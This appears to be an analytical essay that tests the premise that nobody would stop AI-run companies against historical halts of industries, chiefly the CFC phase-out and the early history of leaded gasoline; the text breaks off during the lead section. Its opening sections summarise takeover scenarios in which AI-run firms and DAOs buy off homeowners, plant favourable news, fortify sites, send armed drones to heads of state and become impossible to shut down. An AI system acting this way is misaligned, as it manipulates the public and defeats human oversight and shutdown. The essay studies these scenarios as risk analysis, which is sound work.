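# How societies have halted entrenched profitable industries, and whether they could halt AI-run firms

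## The claim that nobody would stop AI-run companies

An AI-run firm is a company in which AI systems make almost all the decisions, including those that managers used to make. Only a few very small businesses come close to this today. For some years, researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI have asked what would happen if most companies worked this way. In some of their scenarios, humans go extinct even though no machine rebels and nobody intends harm. The companies keep producing, increasingly for each other, until too little farmland and water remain for people.

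Stories of this kind have to explain why people let it happen, since in most versions the process takes years and governments have courts, police and armies. The writers therefore assume that society will not or cannot stop AI-run companies in time. This is the no-intervention premise. It concerns politics and economics more than computing, so history bears on it. Governments have ended or suspended profitable industries before. They stopped the production of ozone-destroying CFCs and the sale of leaded gasoline, gave up nuclear power in some countries, closed much of ordinary business in 2020 and abolished slavery. They have also tried and failed, for example with alcohol. How far these cases apply to AI-run firms depends on exactly what the premise claims.

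### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave the premise its best-known form in March 2021, in a post titled *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his story, called the production web, competing technology companies sell "management assistant" software that reads a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can automate most of their own work by letting the software direct their staff, even in settling conflicts. The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind, which gives other holdouts a strong reason to adopt it.

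The most automated companies then start to trade mainly with each other. They work in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, and are joined by a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything from raw materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together they make everything they need, so they could keep operating if every other company disappeared. Within a few years, most of them have replaced their human workers with software and robots, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

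Goods are by now plentiful and very cheap. The companies switch to purely digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail they need for audits. The boards of directors are still human, but they cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. From outside, each company seems to aim at maximum production, but its real objective is encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters left over from when developers trained the software to imitate productive business practice. Eventually everyone agrees that the companies are working toward the wrong ends, but nobody shuts them down. The companies use up arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen until people can no longer survive.

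Critch then retells the story with the roles changed. In one variant, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries relax theirs too or lose importance. The story ends the same way each time. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that reaches the same result whichever people, firms or machines carry out its steps.

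His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to rejoin them. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead without changing where the group ends up. For the companies, competitive pressure to produce plays the same role as the walkers' dinner plan. It weeds out slow producers, whoever they are, and eventually those are the humans.

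In the restaurant example, Critch remarks, it is sometimes easier to keep one person away by talking the whole group out of going than by persuading only that person. Similarly, he suspects that shutting down or correcting individual AI companies would not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which they all compete. If a regulator closes the most reckless company, its customers go to the next one. Critch calls the problem tractable and allows that some robust agent-agnostic processes do good. But his argument implies that punishing one firm would not stop the production web, and that anyone who wants to stop it has to stop an entire industry, or several.

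The first step of the story has come closer since 2021. Fortune (2026) described a shop and a café where Andon Labs, an AI company, has put AI agents in charge. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs speaks of zero human "decision-makers", but the agent running the San Francisco shop hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs. In a November 2026 press release, Skyfall AI announced that it had bought three businesses and was running them autonomously on its software, with a human owner still setting the direction and making the critical decisions.

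These are tiny firms. Among large companies, AI developers have probably gone furthest in handing work to AI, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) traces how far. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI agents write more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. They led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People have handed over decision-making least. Humans still set the broad research direction and approve steps such as releasing a model, although the leading companies expect AI agents to run the whole research process between 2027 and 2028. This all concerns research inside AI companies. It is evidence that managers will hand over management when software does it well, but not yet evidence of a closed circle of trade among utilities and builders.

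Corporate law may not slow the process much either. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers a company that sells automated tax preparation. If its software is better than human tax specialists, the directors could probably meet their legal duties without having a person check the results. Whether a company can compete with no human oversight would then depend on what is technically feasible.

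### Three claims inside the premise

Critch gives more than one reason why nobody stops the companies, and the reasons need pulling apart, because different facts would refute them.

One claim is that nobody can make a case for harm while goods are cheap. Critch ties this to the consumer welfare standard in American antitrust law, under which courts judge a company's conduct by whether it leaves consumers worse off, chiefly through higher prices or poorer products. A company that sells plenty of good, cheap products passes that test easily, so in the story it is "difficult or impossible" to bring a case, however uneasy people feel.

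He takes this further in a fast version of the story, which lasts a little over a year. A fictional company releases software for automated bargaining, and other developers use it to launch decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), programs that make deals and earn money without human managers. Within five months the DAOs do business with almost every major company. They build free houses and give cars, yachts and sometimes new houses to homeowners who might otherwise fight back as property prices fall. They also feed the public favourable news through anonymous sites. Some officials become worried, but "unlike a pandemic, the DAOs appear to be beneficial", and governments respond more slowly and with less coordination than they would to a disease.

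With that remark, Critch concedes that governments can act quickly against a harm that everyone sees. He was writing a year after governments around the world had closed businesses to slow COVID-19. In his account, the AI-run companies escape because they seem beneficial. The legal half of his argument is weaker, because antitrust is only one branch of law. A legislature can ban a cheap and popular product because it poisons people, whatever the effect on prices. His remaining claim is that nobody could show the harm early enough, or get people to listen.

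*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to take the evidence problem seriously. It considers whether people would notice the harm and coordinate to stop it, and answers "Not necessarily." It argues that companies that profit from replacing people would spend part of their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion, which would bring them more wealth to spend in the same way. People may well notice the harm, then, and still lose the argument over stopping it. The paper's precedent is the tobacco industry, which campaigned for decades to influence both governments and public attitudes.

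A separate claim is that closing the companies would cost more than any government could bear. It appears in the version where the banks adapt. People appeal to officials to shut the production web down, and the officials find no way to do it short of "civil war against the production web companies and the people depending on them". The last part of that phrase matters most. The government's opponents would include ordinary people who get their food and housing from the companies, and not only the owners. (Carl Shulman, a researcher who replied to the post, objected that states facing their own destruction would act.)

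Two years later, Critch retold the story with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), where a shutdown is possible but ruinous. At best, an organized closure is followed by decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and perhaps famine. At worst, humanity goes to war with the companies, or goes extinct before anyone mounts a defence. Critch and Russell compare the AI industry with fossil fuels and tobacco, which people built and then found very hard to shut down or even regulate because the companies interfered with the regulators. They also mention ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees.

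Others have since restated the point about dependence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likens AI infrastructure to the power grid, which nobody can switch off without immense harm, and adds that a government that took AI out of its armed forces would leave the country outmatched. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough. But they argue that delegating decisions to machines does not by itself mean a permanent loss of control, since people may still have the right to decide, something to replace the machines with, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

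How much damage a ban would do depends on when it comes. When the management software first goes on sale, a ban would cost some companies some profit, and the managers would still remember how to manage. Ten years later, the same ban might cut off a country's food supply. Critch and Russell place the failure between those two points. In their summary of the story, people could not agree on when, or by how much, to slow down or stop. If that is right, the lack of early evidence of harm delays a shutdown until it would do serious damage.

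The remaining claim is about force. In the 2021 post, by the time humanity agrees, the companies' facilities are "pervasive, well-defended, and intertwined with our basic needs". Dependence on the facilities for basic needs makes a shutdown harmful, but strong defenses make it impossible, whatever people are willing to sacrifice. Critch gives the least support for the claim about defenses. His slow versions don't specify who defends the factories, or with what. In the fast version, the DAOs contract with mining and construction companies for fortified sites within the first six months, and later send armed drones to visit some heads of state. The 2023 retelling is inconsistent, since it describes the facilities as "secure" and people as unable to stop them, but a few sentences later has people deciding how to stop them physically.

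Defences take time to build, so they would matter only if questions of evidence and cost had already delayed action against the companies for long enough. This argument also has the least precedent. Owners have fought to keep an industry before, as American slaveholders did, but they relied on human soldiers.

Critch has since moved away from "cannot" and toward "will not". In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he put the chance that humanity gradually cedes the Earth to AI and dies out at 50%, on top of a 35% chance of extinction from losing control of one of the first very capable systems. He calls the gradual route industrial dehumanization. He expects between 1% and 10% of people to go along with it willingly, out of selfishness, short-sightedness, dislike of humanity or a belief that machines are its rightful heirs, and he expects them to become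 more powerful as it advances. These percentages are his own judgement, though for the share of willing people he draws on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI. In the 2021 story everyone ends up wanting to stop the companies, whereas here a growing faction with money does not, and whoever proposes a shutdown has to defeat it.

### What counts as halting an industry

An entrenched industry is one whose owners, workers, customers or governments would lose heavily if it stopped. The production web is an extreme case because all four would lose. A halt is a collective decision to end or suspend an industry that could have kept making money.

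One half of that definition excludes horse carriages, and the other excludes human cloning. Carriages disappeared from the streets because customers preferred cars. Nobody had decided to end the trade, so its decline does not show whether a society can give up something it still wants to buy. Many governments banned human cloning before any clinic had sold it, when no companies, workers or customers depended on it. The bans are a mildly encouraging precedent for keeping a technology from starting, but a poor one for stopping a business that half the economy depends on.

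A halt can be a phase-out, an abandonment or a suspension. A phase-out lowers limits over years on a published schedule, which gives companies time to change what they make. In an abandonment, one country makes a political decision to give up an industry that others keep. A suspension is intended from the start to be temporary. The difference matters for AI-run firms because suspending an industry for three months doesn't show that a government could close it permanently. And if AI-run firms need only two years to become indispensable, a phase-out that took twenty is little evidence that a government could stop them in time.

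### Seven questions for each case

The three claims can be put to historical cases as questions about what made a halt possible, or what was missing when one failed.

1. Was the harm shown? Critch's companies survive because nobody can show it. What matters is who produced the evidence, who disputed it, and how long the dispute lasted. The lag is the number of years between the first published warning of harm and the binding order to stop.

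2. Was there a replacement? A ban on one refrigerant is bearable if another will keep food cold. The civil war in the production web threatens because people have no other source of what they need to live.

3. Did part of the industry gain? A ban can hand the market to companies that already sell something else, and those companies may then lobby for it. Critch's own remedy from 2024 works on this principle. He wants to strengthen health care, agriculture, education and entertainment, because businesses that sell to humans have a commercial interest in keeping humans alive.

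4. Who could give and enforce the order? Somebody needs the legal authority, and somebody has to find the factories and make them stop. The regulators in the production web fail at the finding, since they cannot follow the companies' transactions.

5. Were the losers paid or outvoted? Those who lose by a halt will resist it unless someone compensates them or defeats them, at the ballot box or by force. In Critch's fast version the payments run the other way, and the DAOs buy off the homeowners.

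6. Were producers abroad bound? If they were not, the industry may simply move, and the country that acted bears the cost alone. This is how the stricter countries come to grief in the version where the banks adapt.

7. Did the industry need people who could refuse to cooperate? Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served human interests tolerably well largely because they could not run without human beings. Workers can strike, customers can boycott, and officials, police and soldiers can refuse an order. Pay for human labour has stayed at around 60% of American GDP for more than a century, which gives some idea of how much there was to withhold. AI labour weakens strikes directly, because an employer can replace the strikers, and an automated police force or army would not contain anyone who might refuse to fire.

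## Replacing the product: the end of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. General Motors discovered them in the 1920s, and for decades the chemical company DuPont sold them under the name Freon. They were cheap, and much safer than earlier refrigerants because they don't burn and are not toxic. By the 1970s they cooled refrigerators and cars, pushed hairspray out of its can, blew the bubbles in insulating foam and cleaned circuit boards. Governments then phased out almost all production. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, opposed the phase-out for more than a decade before lobbying for it.

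### How a refrigerant destroys ozone

CFCs are so stable that almost nothing near the ground breaks them down. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock, who had built an instrument that could measure traces of them, found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, worked out what would happen to them. In a paper in *Nature* in 1974, they argued that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, which holds most of the Earth's ozone. Ultraviolet light there is strong enough to split off chlorine atoms, and each chlorine atom then goes through a loop of two reactions:

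Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. In the second, a free oxygen atom bonds with the one the chlorine took, releasing the chlorine to react with more ozone. A single chlorine atom can therefore destroy a very large number of ozone molecules.

Ozone shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Molina and Rowland warned at a press conference that a 10% loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States alone (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*). They called for a boycott of CFC spray cans and a ban on them.

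All this was calculated, and nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. But the theory implied that waiting for a measurement would lead to more damage, because CFCs already in the air would go on releasing chlorine for decades after production stopped.

### DuPont defends Freon

By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of the CFC production capacity in the United States and nearly a quarter of the world's. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) follow the company through the next fifteen years, partly with help from DuPont officials.

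DuPont publicly promised to stop making CFCs "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment", and joined other chemical companies in paying academic scientists to test the theory. It also tried to persuade Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for the results. A spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs brought in more than $8 billion a year and employed over 200,000 Americans. Other manufacturers bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and the magazine *Aerosol Age* suggested that Molina and Rowland were KGB agents.

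In 1975 one of DuPont's customers, the household-products maker S.C. Johnson, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other large brands followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and in 1978 federal agencies banned all but essential uses in food, drugs and cosmetics. Spray cans were easy to change because the alternative propellants cost less than CFCs. DuPont was developing a less harmful propellant, but the market switched before the company could sell it.

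American producers could now make more CFCs than they could sell. For over a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation, and DuPont had to give its big buyers large discounts. Most European governments refused to copy the American ban, so ICI in Britain and Atochem in France went on selling CFCs for aerosols. American manufacturers lost about 20% of the world market. In Critch's story, too, a country that acts alone loses business to countries that have not acted.

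In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the rules beyond aerosols, and DuPont helped to found a lobby of CFC makers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The lobby was hardly needed, because the public had lost interest once spray cans were free of CFCs, the Reagan administration disliked new regulation, and the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from 16% to between 2% and 4%. DuPont then stopped funding research on substitutes, on which it had spent some $70 million in the late 1970s, according to the political scientist Robert Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Its chemists had found several candidates, but each was either too toxic or too expensive. Richard Heckert, who later chaired the company, wrote that they "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

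### The change of position

In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had dropped sharply every spring since at least 1981. Japanese researchers had published similar readings a year before without seeing what they meant. Theory had predicted a slow thinning over many decades, and nobody had expected a loss this large or fast. For the next two years, scientists argued over whether industrial chlorine or a natural cause was responsible. But the public could picture a hole more easily than a declining trend, especially once NASA had drawn one in colour. Environmental groups demanded immediate cuts. EPA officials said that only an 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up.

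In June 1986 two scientists in DuPont's Freon division, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reran the calculations with current production figures. Sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for lost aerosol sales, and the company expected growth of several per cent a year to continue. In almost every scenario they tried, that growth caused significant ozone loss. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior management agreed. Steed also thought that Congress or the EPA would impose strict rules on American companies unless the industry acted first. In September 1986, after the Alliance announced that it had changed its position, DuPont said it supported an international limit on CFCs.

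DuPont knew that even a freeze would stop manufacturers from designing next year's air conditioners around a refrigerant that might run short. The company restarted its research on substitutes the same year.

Governments agreed on their first cuts in September 1987. Almost immediately, research aircraft over Antarctica found chlorine monoxide, the ClO of the first reaction, which was strong evidence that CFCs were to blame for the ozone loss. In March 1988 NASA's Ozone Trends Panel, whose only member from industry was McFarland, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Later that month, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

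### What a ban was worth to DuPont

In the late 1980s CFCs cost between $1.30 and $1.75 a kilogram. The industry expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much. (A team of experts working for the EPA in 1987 was more optimistic, and put the cost of making them at only 3 to 5 times that of CFCs.)

Suppose, in round numbers, that a refrigerator sells for $500 and needs one kilogram of CFCs for its coolant and foam. At $1.50 a kilogram, the CFCs make up 0.3% of the price. If the substitute costs ten times as much, the price rises by $13.50, or less than 3%, and few people would put off buying a refrigerator because of that.

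If more than half of the old uses disappear and a seller keeps only 40% of its former volume, its revenue still doubles at five times the old price and quadruples at ten times. The new chemicals also cost more to produce, because they required difficult engineering and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars. DuPont could afford such plants, but most of its smaller competitors could not. It expected to exchange a crowded bulk business with thin margins for a specialty business with few rivals.

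DuPont could not have created this market by itself. Only a rule that took CFCs away from everyone at once could make the substitutes worth selling. As long as somebody sold CFCs for $1.50, a refrigerator maker had no reason to pay $7.50 or $15 for a chemical that cooled no better. If DuPont had closed its CFC plants on its own in 1980, its customers would have gone to ICI or another producer. DuPont's managers themselves faced the difficulty that Critch sees in correcting AI companies one at a time.

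It also mattered that the rule was international. Under a purely American law, European companies might have kept the business that DuPont gave up, as happened with aerosols. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont supported the treaty only after American officials assured it that European producers would gain no advantage. Maxwell and Briscoe call alliances like this one coalitions of "the green and the greedy", and think regulators could look for others wherever some producers stand to gain more from a rule than their competitors do.

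### Statesmanship, science or profit

The people involved told the story differently. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the United Nations Environment Programme, hailed "the beginning of a new era of environmental statesmanship". DuPont's managers said they had followed the science. One of them told Congress that in the week of the 1988 decision, nobody had discussed how it would affect the company's finances.

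That may be true of the week in question. By then, as Maxwell and Briscoe point out, DuPont had been moving towards substitutes for two years and had a clear idea of what they would sell for. A manager at ICI was unimpressed by the announcement for the same reason, and said it had been clear for some time that CFCs would go. The science did matter, since DuPont's own scientists had recommended both of its moves before it made them. But by 1986 the company had stopped holding out for proof. The cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute that year, and DuPont had spent the 1970s arguing that governments should not act until the uncertainties were resolved.

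Profit does not explain the timing either. Substitutes would also have fetched higher prices in 1980 if a ban had been coming, but none was, so DuPont shelved them. Between 1980 and 1986, the ozone hole, the campaigners and the EPA made a ban likely. Once DuPont expected strict rules anyway, it made sense to help write them. Some critics suspected that DuPont wanted a ban because its patents were expiring, but company officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part.

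Falkner is more interested in what happened after 1987. In his view, the companies' real influence was "technological power", meaning control over which substitutes came to market and when. No government seriously considered looking for substitutes itself, so ministers relied on the industry to tell them what was possible. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1989 the German producer Hoechst set itself a deadline of 1995. These commitments allowed governments to agree on dates that had seemed unrealistic a few months earlier.

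He doubts, though, that the ban was a straightforward gain for the producers. They could not make their customers buy the new chemicals. Electronics firms cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, which chemical companies considered the hardest CFC to replace, and the American military required CFC solvents for the equipment it bought. Yet within a few years AT&T, Nortel and others had switched to other cleaning methods, or to processes that needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. In Germany, Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt manufacturer to build refrigerators that ran on hydrocarbons, such as propane and butane. By 1996 hydrocarbon models had 90% of the German household market.

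So DuPont's forecast was too optimistic. This doesn't refute Maxwell and Briscoe, because the company based its decision on what it expected in 1986. But it suggests that a regulator can win over an industry with the prospect of profit, even if competition later takes that profit away.

DuPont was also flexible because CFCs brought in only 2% of its revenue in 1987. At Hoechst the share was about 0.5%. Both companies could drop the product and carry on much as before. An order to end AI-run firms would target how the whole company works, so its owners could not comply and carry on as easily.

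### How the treaty worked

In March 1985, two months before the news of the ozone hole, 34 countries had agreed to cooperate on research, but their agreement mentioned CFCs only in an annex. The Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Community signed on 16 September 1987, set binding limits on five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used to put out fires. Industrialized countries agreed to halve their production and consumption of the CFCs over about ten years.

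A cut of half was not nearly enough to protect the ozone layer, but the treaty was easy to tighten. Panels of experts reported on the state of the atmosphere and on what technology could achieve, and the technology panel included engineers from companies trying to get rid of CFCs. The treaty's members then met to revise the schedule. In London in 1990, they agreed to end CFC production by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the date to 1996. By then the phase-out was running ahead of the rules. In 1991 the technology panel expected consumption to fall to half its 1986 level by 1992, three years before the London schedule required.

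The treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them, then stop exporting CFCs to them, and later stop importing goods from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member that made CFCs would have had trouble exporting them, and one with no CFC factories would have lost its supply. Andersen and colleagues argue that these trade barriers gave even non-members a reason to comply, because nearly all the main producing countries had signed at the start. Each new member also made it more expensive to stay out. In the production web, countries are instead under pressure to stay out of such an agreement.

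Poorer countries had a different objection, which was that industrialized countries had caused the problem and consumed more than 80% of all CFCs. But demand was growing fast in the developing world, and if those countries had stayed out, their growth could have undone the cuts. The treaty gave countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person an extra ten years. In 1990 the richer members also set up a Multilateral Fund to pay the additional costs of switching. Developing countries had also wanted DuPont and its competitors to license their technology, but the companies were not required to. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that looks after the treaty, reported that members agreed at their November 2026 meeting on a budget of $695 million for the fund over the next three years, nearly half of it left over from earlier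 budgets.

The members could also go on making CFCs for essential uses that had no substitute. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less harm to ozone and were DuPont's main short-term replacement, got a much later deadline. In 1995 the members set it at 2020, with another ten years for servicing old equipment. The limits don't apply to chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. The negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of this feedstock would leak and that its use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find that the negotiators were wrong, and that the emissions are delaying the recovery of the ozone layer.

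### The illegal CFC-11 of 2018

Even developing countries had to stop making CFC-11, the gas usually used to make insulating foam, by 2010. But the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch* reports that in 2018 scientists detected an unexpected increase in CFC-11 emissions.

CFC-11 breaks down at a known rate, so scientists can calculate how quickly its concentration in the atmosphere should fall if nobody is making any. Monitoring stations showed that since about 2012 the concentration had been falling half as fast as before. Leaks from old refrigerators and foam could not explain the difference, so somebody was probably producing CFC-11 again.

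To find out where, an international team used measurements from two islands downwind of China, Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Concentrations there jumped whenever the wind came from particular directions. The team ran weather models backwards and traced roughly half of the global increase, and perhaps more, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency had talked to Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese authorities inspected the industry and closed illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had dropped close to their earlier level.

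The price gap that made the ban attractive to DuPont also made it worth evading thirty years later. Inspectors missed the evasion for years, and it was discovered only because CFC-11 stays in the air, where anyone with the right instrument can measure it. Few banned products are so easy to detect from another country, and the digital payments in Critch's story would leave no comparable trace. Monitoring has gaps even for ozone. At the November 2026 meeting, members could not agree on arrangements for new stations in poorly covered regions, or on new measures against illegal trade.

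### The ozone layer now, and the move against HFCs

The treaty has ended 99.5% of the production and use of ozone-depleting substances, according to its Secretariat. The 2022 scientific assessment by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. These assessments are published every four years, and the full 2026 one is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). It may give later dates. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research in which feedstock leaks and debris from space delay full recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

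A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, reaching 10.5 million square miles on 18 September (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). NOAA (2026) attributes the difference to the weather and considers the long-term recovery still on track.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the more durable replacements for CFCs, contain no chlorine and spare the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 their use was growing by 10% to 15% a year, mostly because they were replacing CFCs and HCFCs. That October, the members of the Montreal Protocol met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs by 80% to 85%, with final deadlines between 2036 and 2047 depending on the country. They did this under the existing ozone treaty, with the same fund and the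 same kind of schedule. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the treaty's 198 parties have ratified the change and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. Reporting is again a weak point, since the air contains far more HFC-23, one of the most potent of these gases, than countries' reported figures account for.

The second halt was easier in one respect, because the institutions already existed. But it took seven years to negotiate, and it was necessary because governments and companies had rushed to replace CFCs. Scientists warned as early as 1988 that the most common HCFC might soon be unacceptable as a substitute, but producers expanded their output of it.

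### The seven questions

1. Was the harm shown? Yes, and partly at the industry's expense. After a workshop that DuPont called in 1972, nineteen companies set up a research programme that eventually spent at least $20 million, some of it on studying the ozone hole. The lag was 16 years, from the 1974 paper to the 1990 agreement to end production. For most American spray cans, it was only four.

2. Was there a replacement? There was for aerosols from the start, and for most other uses once a ban was in sight. Only about 15% of the former uses of ozone-depleting substances went over to HFCs. The rest found another technology, used less, or turned out to be dispensable. Equipment already in use was harder. Some 140 million American cars had air conditioners that needed CFCs for servicing, and when DuPont planned to stop production in 1994, the US government, afraid of angry drivers, asked it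 to carry on for another year.

3. Did part of the industry gain? The large producers expected to, and this ended their resistance. Smaller ones, especially in developing countries, could not afford the new plants and lost. Congress reduced the winners' gains in 1990 with a windfall tax on CFCs and an eventual ban on the most widely used HCFC. (AI companies that ask for regulation invite the same suspicion about their motives that DuPont did.)

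4. Who could give and enforce the order? National governments could, under the treaty. Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated production, so the authorities had few factories to watch.

5. Were the losers paid or outvoted? The Multilateral Fund paid the poorer countries. Consumers in rich countries bore most of the remaining cost, in amounts too small and too widely spread for them to organize against it.

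6. Were producers abroad bound? They were not in 1978, and production shifted to Europe. From 1987 the treaty bound nearly all of them.

7. Did the industry need people who could refuse to cooperate? It needed customers, and in 1975 enough of them objected to CFC spray cans that S.C. Johnson and its competitors changed their products before the federal government had ordered anything. Refusal counted for less later on, since hardly anyone was going to give up a refrigerator.

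## Proving harm when the industry pays for the science: leaded gasoline

Tetraethyl lead is a liquid added to gasoline to stop engines from knocking. Knock is the rattle of fuel that ignites too early in the cylinder, and it limits how far engines can compress the fuel to get more power from it. Two to four grams of tetraethyl lead could raise the octane rating of a gallon of gasoline, which measures its resistance to knock. From 1930 to 1976, about 90% of American gasoline contained it. The lead came out of the exhaust as fine particles, which people breathed in and small children swallowed with dust.

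DuPont made the lead additive for gasoline as well as Freon. The CFC makers had paid outside scientists to test whether CFCs were harmful, and some of the results suggested they were. The lead industry paid for nearly all the research on leaded gasoline until the 1960s. One laboratory did most of that research, and its director found no danger to the public. When the American government acted against leaded gasoline, its first reason was that lead ruined catalytic converters, which were then new to cars.

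### The cheapest cure for knock

In December 1921, Thomas Midgley, a researcher at General Motors (GM), discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock. According to Kovarik's *ETHYL* (2005), a history based partly on company papers, Midgley's laboratory knew of other additives, some technically better. Ethyl alcohol also stopped knock, but it had to make up 10% to 20% of the fuel, whereas a penny's worth of lead treated a gallon. Midgley calculated in 1923 that GM could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and earn about $36 million a year.

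Scientists at Harvard, Yale and MIT wrote to warn GM. The US Public Health Service asked whether the additive might be a "serious menace to public health", and Midgley replied that GM had considered the problem very seriously but had no experimental data. Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923. The next year GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey, now Exxon, set up the Ethyl Corporation to market it. The fuel's label used the name "Ethyl" and did not mention lead.

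Making the additive was far more dangerous than pumping it. At Standard Oil's refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, workers squeezed half-molten lead through grates with shovels and boots, and breathed the vapour. In October 1924 some became violent and snatched at imaginary insects. Five died within a week. Others had already died at the GM and DuPont plants, but nobody outside the companies had made the connection. Needleman's *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998) puts the deaths at the three plants at 13 to 15, while Kovarik's history puts them at 19.

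New York City, Philadelphia and the state of New Jersey banned the sale of leaded gasoline. A moratorium on production followed.

### How the bans came undone

The companies blamed the workers' carelessness, pointed out that drivers handled only a very dilute product, and said that nothing else would work. In May 1925 the Public Health Service called a conference in Washington, where Frank Howard of Standard Oil described the additive as a "gift from heaven" that the industry could not give up over a possible hazard. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, told GM's head of research, Charles Kettering, that there were thousands of better things to put in gasoline.

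Kovarik's company papers support her claim, at least in showing that the companies knew of several alternatives. Midgley had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene reduced knock. A few months after the conference, Howard told Kettering that Standard Oil's own benzene blend was too well established around Baltimore and Washington to replace. The organizers had planned to hear from inventors of rival additives over four or five days, but they closed the conference after one day.

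A committee of six medical professors then had a few months to decide whether the public was at risk. It reviewed a study of garage and filling-station workers, some of whom had damaged red blood cells but no outward signs of poisoning. To estimate everyone else's exposure, it relied on an engine test by Ethyl, which suggested that 70% of the lead stayed in the engine, 15% ended up in the crankcase oil, and 15% went into the air. But Ethyl had run its engine for only 1,000 hours, and lead that builds up inside an engine eventually starts coming out. When independent scientists measured street air in the 1960s, they found far more lead than the committee had estimated.

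In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and urged the government to keep investigating. The government did not do so, and the local bans did not last. Within a few years nearly all gasoline contained lead. When Chicago banned leaded gasoline in 1984, the *New York Times* called the ordinance the first of its kind, though the paper had reported the bans of the 1920s.

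### One laboratory

For the next forty years, most of the data on lead came from the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. The industry paid for the laboratory, and its director, Robert Kehoe, was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation. Kehoe taught that lead occurs naturally in the human body and that the body gets rid of lead about as fast as it takes it in. He also taught that lead did no harm below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below it. He put the limit for adults at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood, after experiments in which volunteers ate or breathed lead for months or years.

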